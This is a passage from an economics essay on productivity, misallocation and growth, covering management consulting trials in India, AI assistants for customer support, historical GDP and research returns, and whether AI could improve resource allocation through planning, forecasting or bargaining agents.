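When the researchers returned in 2017, the plants that had received help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted and added a few others, for a net loss of 40 percent of their original improvement. The plants that received only advice had lost 66 percent of their smaller improvement. The gap between the two groups was still about 20 percentage points, close to its 2011 level.

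More than half of the dropped practices disappeared when a new plant manager arrived. Others lapsed when the directors became busy. Practices that had visibly improved quality or stock levels lasted, and for 14 of the 38 practices, no plant that adopted the practice ever dropped it. The firms also copied practices from the helped plants to their other plants, which had caught up by 2017. The practices spread very little from one firm to another.

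Bloom and colleagues estimate that output per worker was 35 percent higher in the helped firms than in the others. This is less certain than the original result, because they had no new production records and inferred output from the number of looms per worker. With only 17 firms, chance could also explain some of the details. But Bloom and colleagues cite research by Michela Giorcelli that found similar long-run gains in Italian companies that sent managers to the United States for training in the 1950s.

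### The reply that better methods cost too much

A defender of efficient markets can argue that firms ignore good methods because adopting them is expensive. On this view, a weak firm is as efficient as a strong one once the cost of adoption is counted, just as a farmer is right not to move workers if moving them costs more than it gains.

The Indian figures are evidence against this. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business support, the consulting cost $75,000 per helped plant at a reduced research rate and would have cost about $250,000 at full price. A plant earning $325,000 more a year would recover the full price in about nine months. Even if the extra profit shrank by 6 percent a year, the rate at which the management improvements faded, the return would be 124 percent a year. If the true gain were a quarter as large, the return would still be about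 26 percent.

The price leaves out the attention that directors had to give the new systems, and they dropped practices when they had less of it to spare. In a few cases, firms tried a practice and decided that it did more harm than good. Lighter consulting for smaller firms has also had less success. Bloom and colleagues mention two such experiments in which the firms gradually abandoned the new practices within three years. Adoption costs probably explain much of the gap for small firms, where a consultant's fee is large relative to any possible gain.

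But owners who had never heard of a practice weren't weighing its cost. One could count ignorance and disbelief as costs too, but then every firm would be efficient by definition, as happens when bargaining costs are counted. Even under that definition, AI could add a lot by making it easier to learn about practices and whether they work.

### AI as a carrier of good practice

Advice from skilled people is expensive because each of them can help only one firm at a time. Software trained on what good workers do can advise thousands of workers at once. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies to its customer support agents while they talked to customers. The 2023 version of their study covered 5,179 agents, according to the review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023).

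Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, report that productivity rose by 15 percent on average in the published version. The least skilled agents gained about 36 percent, and the most experienced gained almost nothing. If a strong agent had been solving twice as many problems an hour as a weak one, gains of 0 and 36 percent would cut the ratio from 2 to 1.47. Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones in their conversations, which suggests how the gap narrowed. In the terms used for the bakeries, the assistant moved people towards best practice but did not improve best practice itself.

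A field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, found smaller gains and a less tidy pattern. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports how access to an AI assistant changed the work of customer service agents, whom the researchers had grouped by their earlier performance:

| Agents' earlier performance | Time to identify the customer's problem | Length of the whole chat |
|---|---|---|
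| Weakest fifth | −6.4% | −5.7% |
| Second fifth | −10.4% | No clear change |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | −2.3% |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | No clear change |
| Strongest fifth | −3.9% | No clear change |

Agents in the middle gained most on the step of working out what was wrong. Only the weakest and middle groups finished their chats noticeably sooner. A 5.7 percent shorter chat lets an agent handle about 6 percent more customers, far below the 36 percent in the earlier study. But the table understates the effect of using the assistant because it includes agents who had access to it but didn't use it.

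#### When the strong gain more

In customer support the same problems recur, so good answers already exist for the AI to pass on. Results are more mixed where the user has to decide what to ask and whether to believe the answer. Cho and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and others in which management consultants did better with AI on tasks that suited it. On a task chosen to lie beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those who did not. Newer models can do more, but users who can't tell which tasks are beyond the AI's abilities still risk such errors.

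*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject, some with AI and some with ordinary materials. AI raised performance on average. The gains depended on how well people questioned the AI and checked its answers, not on their grades or earlier knowledge. The people most skilled at this gained a lot, while the least skilled gained little or did worse. Giving people a diagram of the subject's main concepts narrowed the differences, which suggests that a simple aid can replace some of this skill.

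Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the Indian one, giving small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser over WhatsApp. The adviser made no difference on average, because owners who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. The Indian mills had consultants who stayed for months and adjusted each change until it worked, whereas the Kenyan owners had to pick out the useful advice and carry it out alone. AI that can do the work itself, not just recommend it, might make up some of that difference.

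AI can also slow down experts. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI, yet believed that it had made them faster. Programming tools are much better now, so the 19 percent is a poor guide to their current effect. But the programmers' mistaken belief is still a reason to doubt workers' own reports of how much time AI saves them.

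#### Between firms

An AI assistant that helps weaker workers most can still widen the gap between firms if the more productive firms adopt it first. The OECD's *A reflection on the past 10 years, and future priorities* notes that only a small share of firms had adopted AI, and that these firms were typically already more productive and had more skilled staff. It leaves open whether the same will be true of generative AI, which costs less to adopt.

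Workers also seem to take AI know-how with them when they change jobs. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) traces AI workers' moves between more than 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired from others that had invested heavily in AI, but only if the previous employer had few layers of management and ran many quick experiments. The data are observational, and companies that attract such workers may be improving for other reasons. Still, the result resembles what happened in India, where practices spread easily within firms but hardly at all between them.

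Faster copying would raise the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate, though the gain could be sizeable. If AI let ordinary manufacturers adopt the leaders' methods five years sooner than they do now, and the leaders' productivity kept growing at 2.8 percent a year, the followers would end up about 15 percent more productive than otherwise.

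## How far the frontier has moved since 1800

An economist in 1900 could have argued that little room was left for improvement, because Britain and the United States had competitive markets and factory owners had every reason to put workers and machines to their best uses. If this economist had known the 43 percent gain that Hsieh and Klenow estimated for American manufacturing in 1997, they might have taken it as the most that better allocation could add to the whole economy.

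The economic historians Bolt and van Zanden put American GDP per person in 1900 at $8,038, in 2011 prices. Adding 43 percent gives about $11,500. Americans had passed that level by 1940, despite the Great Depression, and reached $53,015 in 2016. Growth elsewhere was also large:

| | GDP per person, 1900 | GDP per person, 2016 | Multiple | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $7,594 | $37,334 | 4.9 | 1.4% |
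| United States | $8,038 | $53,015 | 6.6 | 1.6% |
| Germany | $4,758 | $44,689 | 9.4 | 1.9% |
| East Asia | $1,086 | $15,698 | 14.5 | 2.3% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $850 | $3,491 | 4.1 | 1.2% |
| World | $2,212 | $14,700 | 6.6 | 1.6% |

World GDP per person grew by 0.8 percent a year between 1820 and 1900, about half the rate after 1900. According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which uses a newer version of the same data, it rose 1,271 percent from 1820 to 2020, or almost fourteenfold.

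The early figures are rough. According to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, no official statistics fully cover GDP before 1900, so historians often infer it from wages and the size of cities. But the rise is too large for such errors to explain. Even if Americans in 1900 were 50 percent richer than estimated, their GDP per person still more than quadrupled by 2016.

Some of this growth came from copying. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2015), in *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*, point out that countries behind the leader can grow by adopting its innovations, while the leader needs better technology and institutions to grow. The United States was already 26 percent ahead of Britain by 1907–09, so its record is the best guide to how fast the frontier itself moved.

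An economist in 1900 who correctly saw that gains from reallocation were limited would have been wrong to conclude that output was limited too. The record shows that output per person can rise more than sixfold even when markets work well and reallocation can add only so much. It doesn't prove that the next century will go the same way.

### More machines or better methods

Americans in 2016 also had far more machines and buildings than in 1900, so better methods were not the only source of growth. Economists separate the two with growth accounting, which rearranges Solow's formula for TFP growth. In terms of output per hour worked, the formula becomes

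growth of output per hour = growth of TFP + (capital's share × growth of capital per hour)

If output per hour grows by 2 percent, capital per hour grows by 3 percent, and capital's share is one third, then capital explains one percentage point of the growth and TFP explains the other one.

Solow (1957), in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*, applied this to American private business outside farming. Output per hour rose from 62.3 cents in 1909 to $1.275 in 1949, in constant prices, while his index of technical change rose from 1 to 1.809. Dividing $1.275 by 1.809 gives 70.5 cents, the amount an hour's work would have produced in 1949 with the extra capital but the methods of 1909. So capital accounted for about 8 of the 65 extra cents, or one eighth, and technical change for the rest.

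Solow's "technical change" is the same as TFP growth, so it also includes gains from better schooling and reallocation. Baqaee and Farhi attribute about half of American TFP growth between 1997 and 2015 to reallocation.

Modern accounts give capital a much larger role than Solow did. In a joint account with the Bureau of Labor Statistics covering 1997–2024, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA 2026) calls it a robust finding that capital input accounts for the largest share of long-term American growth. One reason for the difference is that BEA explains total output, which grows partly because a larger workforce needs more machines, whereas Solow explained output per hour. BEA also counts software and research as capital, so some of what Solow would have called technical change now appears as investment.

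Other economists using long-run data still find that technology matters most. In *Total Factor Productivity in Advanced Countries*, Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat conclude that TFP was the main source of twentieth-century GDP growth in the United States, the euro area, Britain and Japan.

Growth accounting also understates how much growth depends on new methods. In Lucas's American example, it would attribute a quarter of the growth per person to capital, but that part would eventually stop too if methods stopped improving.

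### The doctors and lawyers of 1960

Reallocation has also sometimes been a large source of growth. In 1960, 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers were white men, and by 2010 the figure was 62 percent. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School in 1952 and could only get a job as a legal secretary.

To estimate what this cost, Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2019), in *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth*, assume that women and Black men were born with the same talents, relative to white men, in every generation. If so, changes in who became a lawyer must reflect changes in barriers or preferences. They use census-style data on jobs and pay to tell three forces apart:

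- Discrimination at work acts like a tax on pay, and affects people of all ages in the same year.
- Barriers to learning, such as colleges that did not admit women, stay with a generation for its whole career.
- Preferences should show up in wages. If women had simply disliked law, employers would have had to pay female lawyers unusually well compared with men, and they did not.

Falling barriers to work and learning explain 41.5 percent of the growth in American market GDP per person between 1960 and 2010. Taken separately, falling barriers to learning explain 36 percent and falling discrimination at work explains 8 percent.

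Part of this gain came from women moving from unpaid work at home into paid jobs, which GDP counts entirely as growth because it leaves out work at home. When Hsieh and colleagues include the value of that work, the share of growth explained by falling barriers drops to about 33 percent. The share also depends on why people choose their jobs, and falling barriers explain about a fifth of growth in market GDP per person if people choose only by taste and would be equally good at any job.

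Market GDP per person rose 2.7-fold between 1960 and 2010. If falling barriers accounted for 41.5 percent of each year's growth, GDP per person was about 50 percent higher in 2010 than it would have been with the barriers of 1960. If they accounted for a fifth, it was about 22 percent higher. In either case, the loss from keeping the 1960 barriers would have been hundreds of times larger than the loss Harberger found from monopoly in 1954.

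For a long time, competition did little to remove this waste. A law firm could have profited by hiring O'Connor, but no employer could have profited much by opening colleges to women or improving schools for Black children, because other employers would have hired most of the graduates.

The gain was a one-time rise in the level of output, and most of it has already happened. Hsieh and colleagues calculate that removing the barriers that remained in 2010 would raise GDP by 9.9 percent. Most of the gains came between 1970 and 2000, and they give this as one reason to be less optimistic about growth since then. The remaining 59 percent of growth since 1960 came from technology and rising returns to schooling, which affected every group.

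### Factories built around a steam engine

A new technology can look unimpressive beside an old system that people have spent decades perfecting. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) gives the example of electric power, drawing on the economic historian Paul David.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners placed machines where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors. When electricity arrived, the easiest change was to replace the engine with a large motor and keep the shafts and belts. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, put them all on one floor, and stop one without stopping the others. Reorganizing a factory this way usually required a new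 building.

An engineer who tested electricity in an old factory building could have greatly underestimated its value. In a hypothetical factory, power is 5 percent of costs, and a large electric motor cuts the power bill by 40 percent, which saves 2 percent of total costs. Redesigning the factory to get 25 percent more output from the same inputs would cut the cost of each unit by 20 percent, ten times as much.

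Farrell's index would not have measured the larger gain either, because a good steam factory would have scored close to 100 percent as long as its rivals also ran on steam.

American factories took about half a century to electrify. They began in the 1890s, but electricity did not overtake steam until around 1920, and the transition was complete only in the 1940s. David called the electric factory "a long-delayed and far from automatic business", which gained momentum only after 1914–17. Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe later argued that the largest gains came only once firms had learned to organise production around electric power. An owner with a well-run steam plant therefore had good reason to wait, because the staff knew how to run it and would have been beginners in an electric one.

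Tractors spread slowly for a different reason. Farmers in the Wheat Belt of Kansas and the Dakotas adopted them in the 1920s, but tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt. According to Daniel Gross, whose research Rinehart cites, the first tractors suited only a narrow range of jobs, and manufacturers had to develop more general machines before most farmers could use them.

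Economists disagree about how much of the period's growth came from electricity. *Long-run TFP Growth* (Cette, Fernald and Mojon, 2020) identifies two great waves of productivity growth since 1890, one from electrification and one from information technology. But *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, which re-estimates American TFP for 1899–1941, finds that growth was spread broadly across sectors and had many sources, rather than being driven by a single dominant technology such as electricity. The history of the factory is good evidence that large gains can be delayed until production is redesigned, but weaker evidence that one invention can raise productivity across a whole economy.

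Rinehart expects generative AI to raise productivity only as firms learn to reorganise around it. The delay could be shorter than it was with electricity, because a company can install software without putting up a new building. Still, a trial that adds AI to an existing job leaves out the gains from reorganising, much like a test of an electric motor in a factory that kept its old drive shaft.

### What research is worth to everyone else

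Even an economy that allocates all its workers and machines perfectly may spend too little on finding new methods. Economists call this dynamic inefficiency. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate its scale by imagining that the United States stops all research for one year, assuming that all growth in output per person comes from research.

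The country would save what it spends on research, about 2.7 percent of GDP, once. But it would miss a year's growth of about 1.8 percent, so its output would be 1.8 percent lower in every later year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a permanent loss of that size is worth 1.8/0.05, or 36 percent of one year's GDP. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of $13.30 for each dollar of research:

benefit per dollar = (growth rate ÷ interest rate) ÷ research's share of GDP

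The assumption that research causes all growth gives research too much credit. New methods also take years to spread, and they often need new machines, so part of the credit belongs to investment in those machines. Jones and Summers adjust for these factors and find it hard to get an estimate below $4 of benefit per dollar spent, while counting benefits such as better health can raise the estimate above $20. These are average returns on all research. An additional dollar would probably earn less, since firms and governments presumably fund the most promising projects first.

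*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) estimated the return on extra research using American companies' accounts and patents from the 1980s and 1990s. When a company does research, firms that work on similar technology learn from it, while firms that sell similar products lose customers to it. These are often different firms. For example, IBM, Apple, Intel and Motorola all worked on related technology, but IBM and Apple competed in computers, and Intel and Motorola in chips. The paper measured closeness in technology separately from closeness in products so that it could estimate each effect.

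The learning effect was much larger. Each extra dollar of research earned 21 cents a year for the company that paid for it and 55 cents a year for society as a whole. At that rate, moving 1 percent of GDP into research for one year would raise output by up to 0.55 percent a year until the knowledge went out of date.

Both estimates are indirect, but both imply that research earns society far more than it costs. Stiglitz had warned that patent races could produce too much research or too little, and this evidence points clearly to too little. The argument from efficient markets is also weakest for research. A company stops paying for research when its own return falls to what it could earn elsewhere, even if the next project would still be very valuable to everyone else. Nobody can profit from closing this gap, because nobody can charge all the firms that learn from the result.

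### Ideas are getting harder to find

Technological progress also takes more research than it used to. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the rate of technological progress divided by the amount of research behind it. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

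"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" finds that research productivity has fallen in crop yields, medicine and the American economy as a whole. Since the 1930s, research effort in the United States has grown by a factor of 23 while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, so the rate of progress is a little over half what it was. Research productivity has been halving about every 13 years, so a country would have to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same speed.

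This is better evidence for the sceptical side than anything about misallocation, because it concerns the frontier itself. Suppose the number of researchers stopped growing, and each 1 percent improvement in technology made research 3 percent less productive, which is roughly the ratio in the data for the whole economy. If technology is now improving by 1 percent a year, its level after t years would be

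(1 + 0.03 × t)^(1/3)

times today's. After fifty years technology would be 36 percent better, against 64 percent if progress had stayed at 1 percent a year. After a hundred years it would be 59 percent better, against 170 percent. The frontier would keep moving, but more and more slowly.

Recent growth looks like a mild version of this. Cette and colleagues find a persistent slowdown in TFP growth in the United States, the euro area, Britain and Japan, most of which they can't explain by changes in the quality of workers and equipment.

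In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort and colleagues (2025) followed American firms' patents over 46 years. They found that patents per researcher rose and that the link between patents and growth stayed fairly stable. If they are right, growth slowed for some reason other than ideas becoming harder to find. But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a company can take out more of them without inventing anything more useful.

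The high returns to research are consistent with its falling productivity. Jones and Summers used recent growth and research spending, so their $13.30 already reflects how hard ideas have become to find. Research still returns much more to society than it costs, but a fixed number of researchers could not sustain the growth of the past century. It therefore matters whether AI could supply the extra research effort.

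### A limit on multiplication

In 2026, AI moved the frontier in multiplying very long whole numbers, where experts thought it had stopped. Computer scientists measure a multiplication method by how the number of steps grows with n, the number of digits in each number. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps. According to Scientific American, mathematicians had suspected since antiquity that nobody could do better. In 1960 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov challenged a seminar to prove it. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, instead found a method that takes only about n^1.58 steps, according to Communications of the ACM.

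In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a much faster way to multiply large integers, and conjectured that n log n steps would be enough for n-digit numbers. Fifty years later, Harvey and van der Hoeven achieved this in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Most experts believed that no method could use fewer steps.

In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by one of its models, that multiplies two n-digit integers in about n × (log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is a tiny number. That number of steps grows more slowly than n log n. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, remarks that, unlike this algorithm, most of the other remarkable results in the same release had been "supposed to be true".

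At first ε was 2^−182, a decimal point followed by 54 zeros and then 163. Within a week others had raised it to about 0.0016, according to Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records. Here is what each method implies for two numbers of a million digits, leaving out constant factors and taking logarithms to base 2:

| Method | Order of steps | Steps for million-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
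| School method | n² | 1 trillion |
| Karatsuba, 1960 | n^1.58 | 3 billion |
| Schönhage and Strassen, 1971 | n log n log log n | 86 million |
| Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2021 | n log n | 20 million |
| Improved AI method, October 2026 | n (log n)^0.9984 | 19.8 million |

The new method saves about half a percent of the steps. Harvey still considers it an enormous theoretical advance, because the saving keeps growing with n and eventually exceeds those of several earlier breakthroughs. In November OpenAI went further with a related problem, the Fourier transform, which MRI scanners and mobile phones constantly use to break signals into their frequencies. According to *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier 2026), the minimum number of steps is about n times the square root of log n in the standard theoretical model. For a million samples, n is multiplied by about 4.5 instead of 20.

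These savings have brought no practical gain so far, because the older algorithms are still faster for any numbers that people actually multiply. In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls the multiplication algorithm "galactic", meaning that its constant factors are too large for it to be useful at any practical size. The same was already true of the 2021 method.

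## Whether AI could allocate resources better than markets do

AI could also raise output by putting existing workers and machines to better use. It might replace market decisions with a central plan, or help people in markets make better decisions. Economists have argued about central planning for a century, and their debate is a good guide to how much calculation alone can achieve.

### What prices do

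Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that anyone who had all the relevant facts could work out the best allocation by logic, but he argued that nobody has them. One person knows that a machine is idle, another that a ship is sailing half empty. Statistics lose most of this knowledge, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality.

Prices let people respond to changes they don't know about. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, so tin users economise and other firms make more of the substitutes, though hardly any of them need to know about the mine. Hayek thought these adjustments were imperfect but moved people in the right direction.

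He was replying to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, economists who had argued in the 1930s that a planning board could find the same allocation by trial and error. The board would raise a price when demand exceeded supply and lower it when supply exceeded demand. On the two farms, the board could announce a wage and ask each farmer how many workers he wanted:

| Wage (tonnes) | Farm A wants | Farm B wants | Total, with 100 available |
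|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| 1.25 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| 1.10 | 83 | 21 | 103 |
| 1.118 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The board finds the best split without learning how either farm turns workers into grain, but it does so by running something very like a market. The theory paper *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013) supports Hayek by comparing markets, where people keep responding to each other, with a planner to whom everyone sends information. It adds that Lange's back-and-forth planning can essentially simulate a market, so it has no informational advantage over one.

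In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange proposed a simpler answer, which was to solve the equations on a computer "in less than a second". He now saw the market as a pre-electronic computing device, slow and prone to business cycles. He conceded that some problems would be too big for any computer, and that planners would still have to check their forecasts for consumer goods against actual sales.

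To allocate resources better than markets do, a computer would have to calculate the plan, collect the facts that go into it, and get people to report those facts truthfully.

### Calculating the plan

The planner's basic problem is a linear program, which means choosing quantities that maximise a total without breaking a set of limits. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, gives the number of steps that the best general methods need as proportional to

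(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits, and ε is the error the planner will accept. With m and n growing together, a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. A central plan would also have to cover locations, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. With a thousand locations, the plan would have to set 12 billion quantities. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve the 12-million-product version in one second. The full plan would still take about a thousand years, because solving time grows much faster than the number of quantities.

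That estimate is out of date. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck, 2026) reports solving a problem with 13.6 billion quantities in 32 minutes on 76 graphics processors, the type of chip that also runs AI. The method repeats a simple calculation many times, and the work in each round grows roughly in proportion to the number of links between quantities and limits.

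Their problem, an artificial one about moving goods through a network, was much simpler than an economy. Each quantity appeared in only about three limits, whereas a real product competes with others for labour, energy and many materials. A problem with just 32 million quantities took them eight hours, and they couldn't solve a harder version of it. Nobody knows how long it would take to compute a plan for a whole economy, but size alone is no longer a good reason to think it impossible.

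Fixed costs are harder to deal with. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs almost as much half empty as full, so the planner has to decide whether to run it at all. Fifty such yes-or-no decisions have about a quadrillion combinations, and no known method solves every problem of this kind quickly. But fixed costs also break the conditions under which the welfare theorem guarantees that markets are efficient. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) argues that we should compare a perfect plan that nobody can compute with the approximation that markets do compute. A planner with the right facts and a good approximation of its own could still do better than a market.

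### Collecting what people know

In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) compared a planner and a market in the same simulated economies, each with 150 sectors. On an index of failures such as unmet demand and inequality, where lower is better, the planner averaged 0.10 and the market 0.31. But the planner had a table of the inputs that every industry needed, and the simulated firms made no use of it. In a typical run, 41 percent of sectors had no firm at all. Fernández Salguero points out these flaws and doesn't claim that planning would outperform markets in reality. The result is also consistent with Hayek's argument against central planning, which was that a real planner couldn't gather the data that this one was given.

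Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI makes it much easier to centralise such data. Software can learn skills from recordings of people at work, and it can process far more reports than a manager can read. Retailers had already moved in this direction. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops by satellite from 1987, and its head office came to decide what each shop stocked.

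Their model compares two effects. Central control lets a head office coordinate its branches, which multiplies the value of each local manager's effort by λ. Local ownership gives managers more reason to make an effort, because they could earn a share α of that value on their own. If local knowledge can't be transferred, local ownership is always better. If it can, central ownership is better whenever

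λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

where N is the number of branches and K is the number whose information the head office can process.

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If the head office can keep track of only 50 of them, central ownership is better under the formula once coordination makes managers' effort 2.4 times as valuable. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, the threshold falls to 1.2. The formula gives a sufficient condition, so central ownership might also be better below these thresholds.

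Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms and more concentrated industries as a result. They also name limits, such as rare situations with little data, but expect these to matter less over time.

Walmart is still far from a planned economy, because it buys from suppliers at market prices and learns what people want from what they choose to pay for. *Crisis without Collapse* extends this into a general objection to AI planners. They learn people's preferences from records of how people spend limited budgets, so a planner that abolished prices would lose that source of knowledge. The paper presents this as an argument, not a theorem, and concedes that it would fail if there were another reliable way to learn preferences. The objection is strong against a plan without consumer markets but much weaker against Lange's proposal, which would have kept them.

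A planner also has to decide what the plan should achieve. Shalizi points out that this requires setting the relative value of every good, down to how many towels are worth one nappy, and that people disagree about these values. Markets resolve the disagreement by giving more weight to people with more money, which he finds repugnant. More capable AI could describe the options better, but it would not remove the disagreement.

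### Getting truthful answers

A factory manager who understates capacity to a central planner gets an easier production target. A faster computer would not prevent this kind of deception, and people mislead each other in markets too.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz called a system incentive compatible if people do best by telling the truth. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), written when Hurwicz shared the economics prize, uses the sale of a piano to show why this is hard to achieve. Erika owns the piano, Peter might buy it, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Both name a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Erika gains by asking for more than the piano is worth to her, since she loses only the least valuable deals and gets a better price on the rest. Peter gains by offering less than it is worth to him.

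Suppose Peter's and Erika's values for the piano are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that under the best possible voluntary system, Peter and Erika trade only when the piano is worth at least $250 more to him than to her. Only 56 percent of the worthwhile trades happen, but the missed ones are the least valuable, so the two get 84 percent of the possible gains.

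An outsider could remove the incentive to lie by subsidizing the trade. If Peter paid Erika's stated value and Erika received Peter's, neither could improve their own price by lying. But Erika would receive more than Peter paid, and the outsider would have to cover the difference, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

More calculation doesn't stop people from exaggerating when they bargain, because an AI agent bargaining for someone would exaggerate too. AI could make facts harder to hide, for example by checking a factory's claims against its electricity use, but it could also help people invent more convincing figures. Competition reduces the problem, since a seller who asks too much loses the sale to a rival.

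AI makes it much easier to compute how to allocate resources, somewhat easier to collect the knowledge this requires, and only a little easier to get truthful reports. It is therefore more likely to improve allocation by helping firms and markets than by replacing markets with a plan. The gains can't exceed the output now lost to misallocation, which is probably 5 to 20 percent of output in American manufacturing.

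### Better forecasts for firms

Firms have to buy machines and hire people before they know how much they will sell. Suppose one of the two farms will have good rain and the other a drought, but nobody knows in spring which farm will get the rain. With L workers, the farm with rain will harvest 20√L tonnes and the other 10√L. Without a forecast, the best choice is to send 50 workers to each, which yields 212.1 tonnes. With a perfect forecast, 80 workers would go to the wetter farm and the total harvest would be 223.6 tonnes.

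A forecast that is right four times out of five would raise the average harvest to 216.3 tonnes if the farmers made the best use of it. This increase is only a little over a third of the gain from a perfect forecast, because the farmers have to hedge against the forecast being wrong.

In *Information, Misallocation, and Aggregate Productivity* (2016), the economists Joel David, Hugo Hopenhayn and Venky Venkateswaran estimated the losses from such uncertainty. They used firms' accounts and share prices to infer how much firms knew when they invested. Uncertainty lowered total factor productivity (TFP) by 7 to 10 percent and output by 10 to 14 percent in China and India. The losses in the United States were smaller but still significant. Firms learned mostly from their own information and very little from the stock market.

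In their model, the productivity loss is proportional to the variance of what firms fail to predict. If AI forecasts halved that variance, TFP in China and India would rise by roughly 4 to 5 percent. Nobody has shown that AI can do this, and some of the uncertainty comes from events that no forecaster could foresee.

### Search and bargaining by AI agents

People also lose output because finding and dealing with the right partner takes so much effort. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens when AI agents search, negotiate and pay on people's behalf. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued that this effort explains why firms exist. For almost nothing, an agent can ask fifty plumbers for quotes or notice that its owner is on the wrong phone contract.

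Cheap AI agents could also make better kinds of market practical. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way to match workers with employers. Each worker applies to their favourite employer, which provisionally keeps the best applicants and rejects the rest. Rejected workers apply to their next choice, and this repeats until none of them has an employer left to try. In the final matching, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they have. Most job sites don't use this method, partly because few people can rank a thousand jobs, but an agent could produce a ranking from a description of what the worker wants.

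AI agents would also make it easier to bargain with many people. In the earlier example of the factory whose smoke bothers ten thousand households, agents could contact every household in an afternoon. But households would still be tempted to understate what clean air is worth to them.

How much consumers gain depends on whose interests the agent serves. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agents that users bring themselves and agents that a shop or platform provides. A platform's own agent may work better on its site, but it can also steer people towards what the platform wants to sell.

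Evidence from hiring is encouraging. In a 2025 experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, 70,000 applicants were interviewed by a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or whichever of the two they chose. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers than human interviews, 18 percent more people starting work, and 17 percent more still employed a month later. The extra hires were about as likely as the others to stay for the first month. The experiment doesn't show how much output rose, because some of the people hired would otherwise have found work elsewhere.

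### How much slack the measured gains reveal

AI has found small gains in systems that engineers had already tuned for years. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, writes variations of a program, tests them and builds on the best. Google used it to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine whose memory is full can't take another job even if half of its processors are idle, so a good rule keeps memory and processor use in balance. The new rule recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity.

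Saving 0.7 percent of its computing is valuable to Google, since that is $70 million of every $10 billion spent. The small size of the saving suggests that the old rule was already good. But it is only a lower bound on the slack, because AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule of a particular kind, and redesigning the machines or the jobs might save much more.

Matching passengers with drivers produced a far bigger gain. In 2016 Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger compared taxis with UberX, a ride-hailing service, in several American cities. The share of miles driven with a passenger was about 50 percent higher for UberX drivers than for taxi drivers, and the share of working time spent with a passenger was about 30 percent higher. The difference in miles means that UberX drivers drive about a third fewer miles than taxi drivers to carry the same passengers the same distance.

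Cramer and Krueger attributed the gain partly to Uber's software, and also to its size, its flexible hours and prices, and inefficient taxi regulation. Cities could therefore have achieved some of the gain without new technology by changing their rules.

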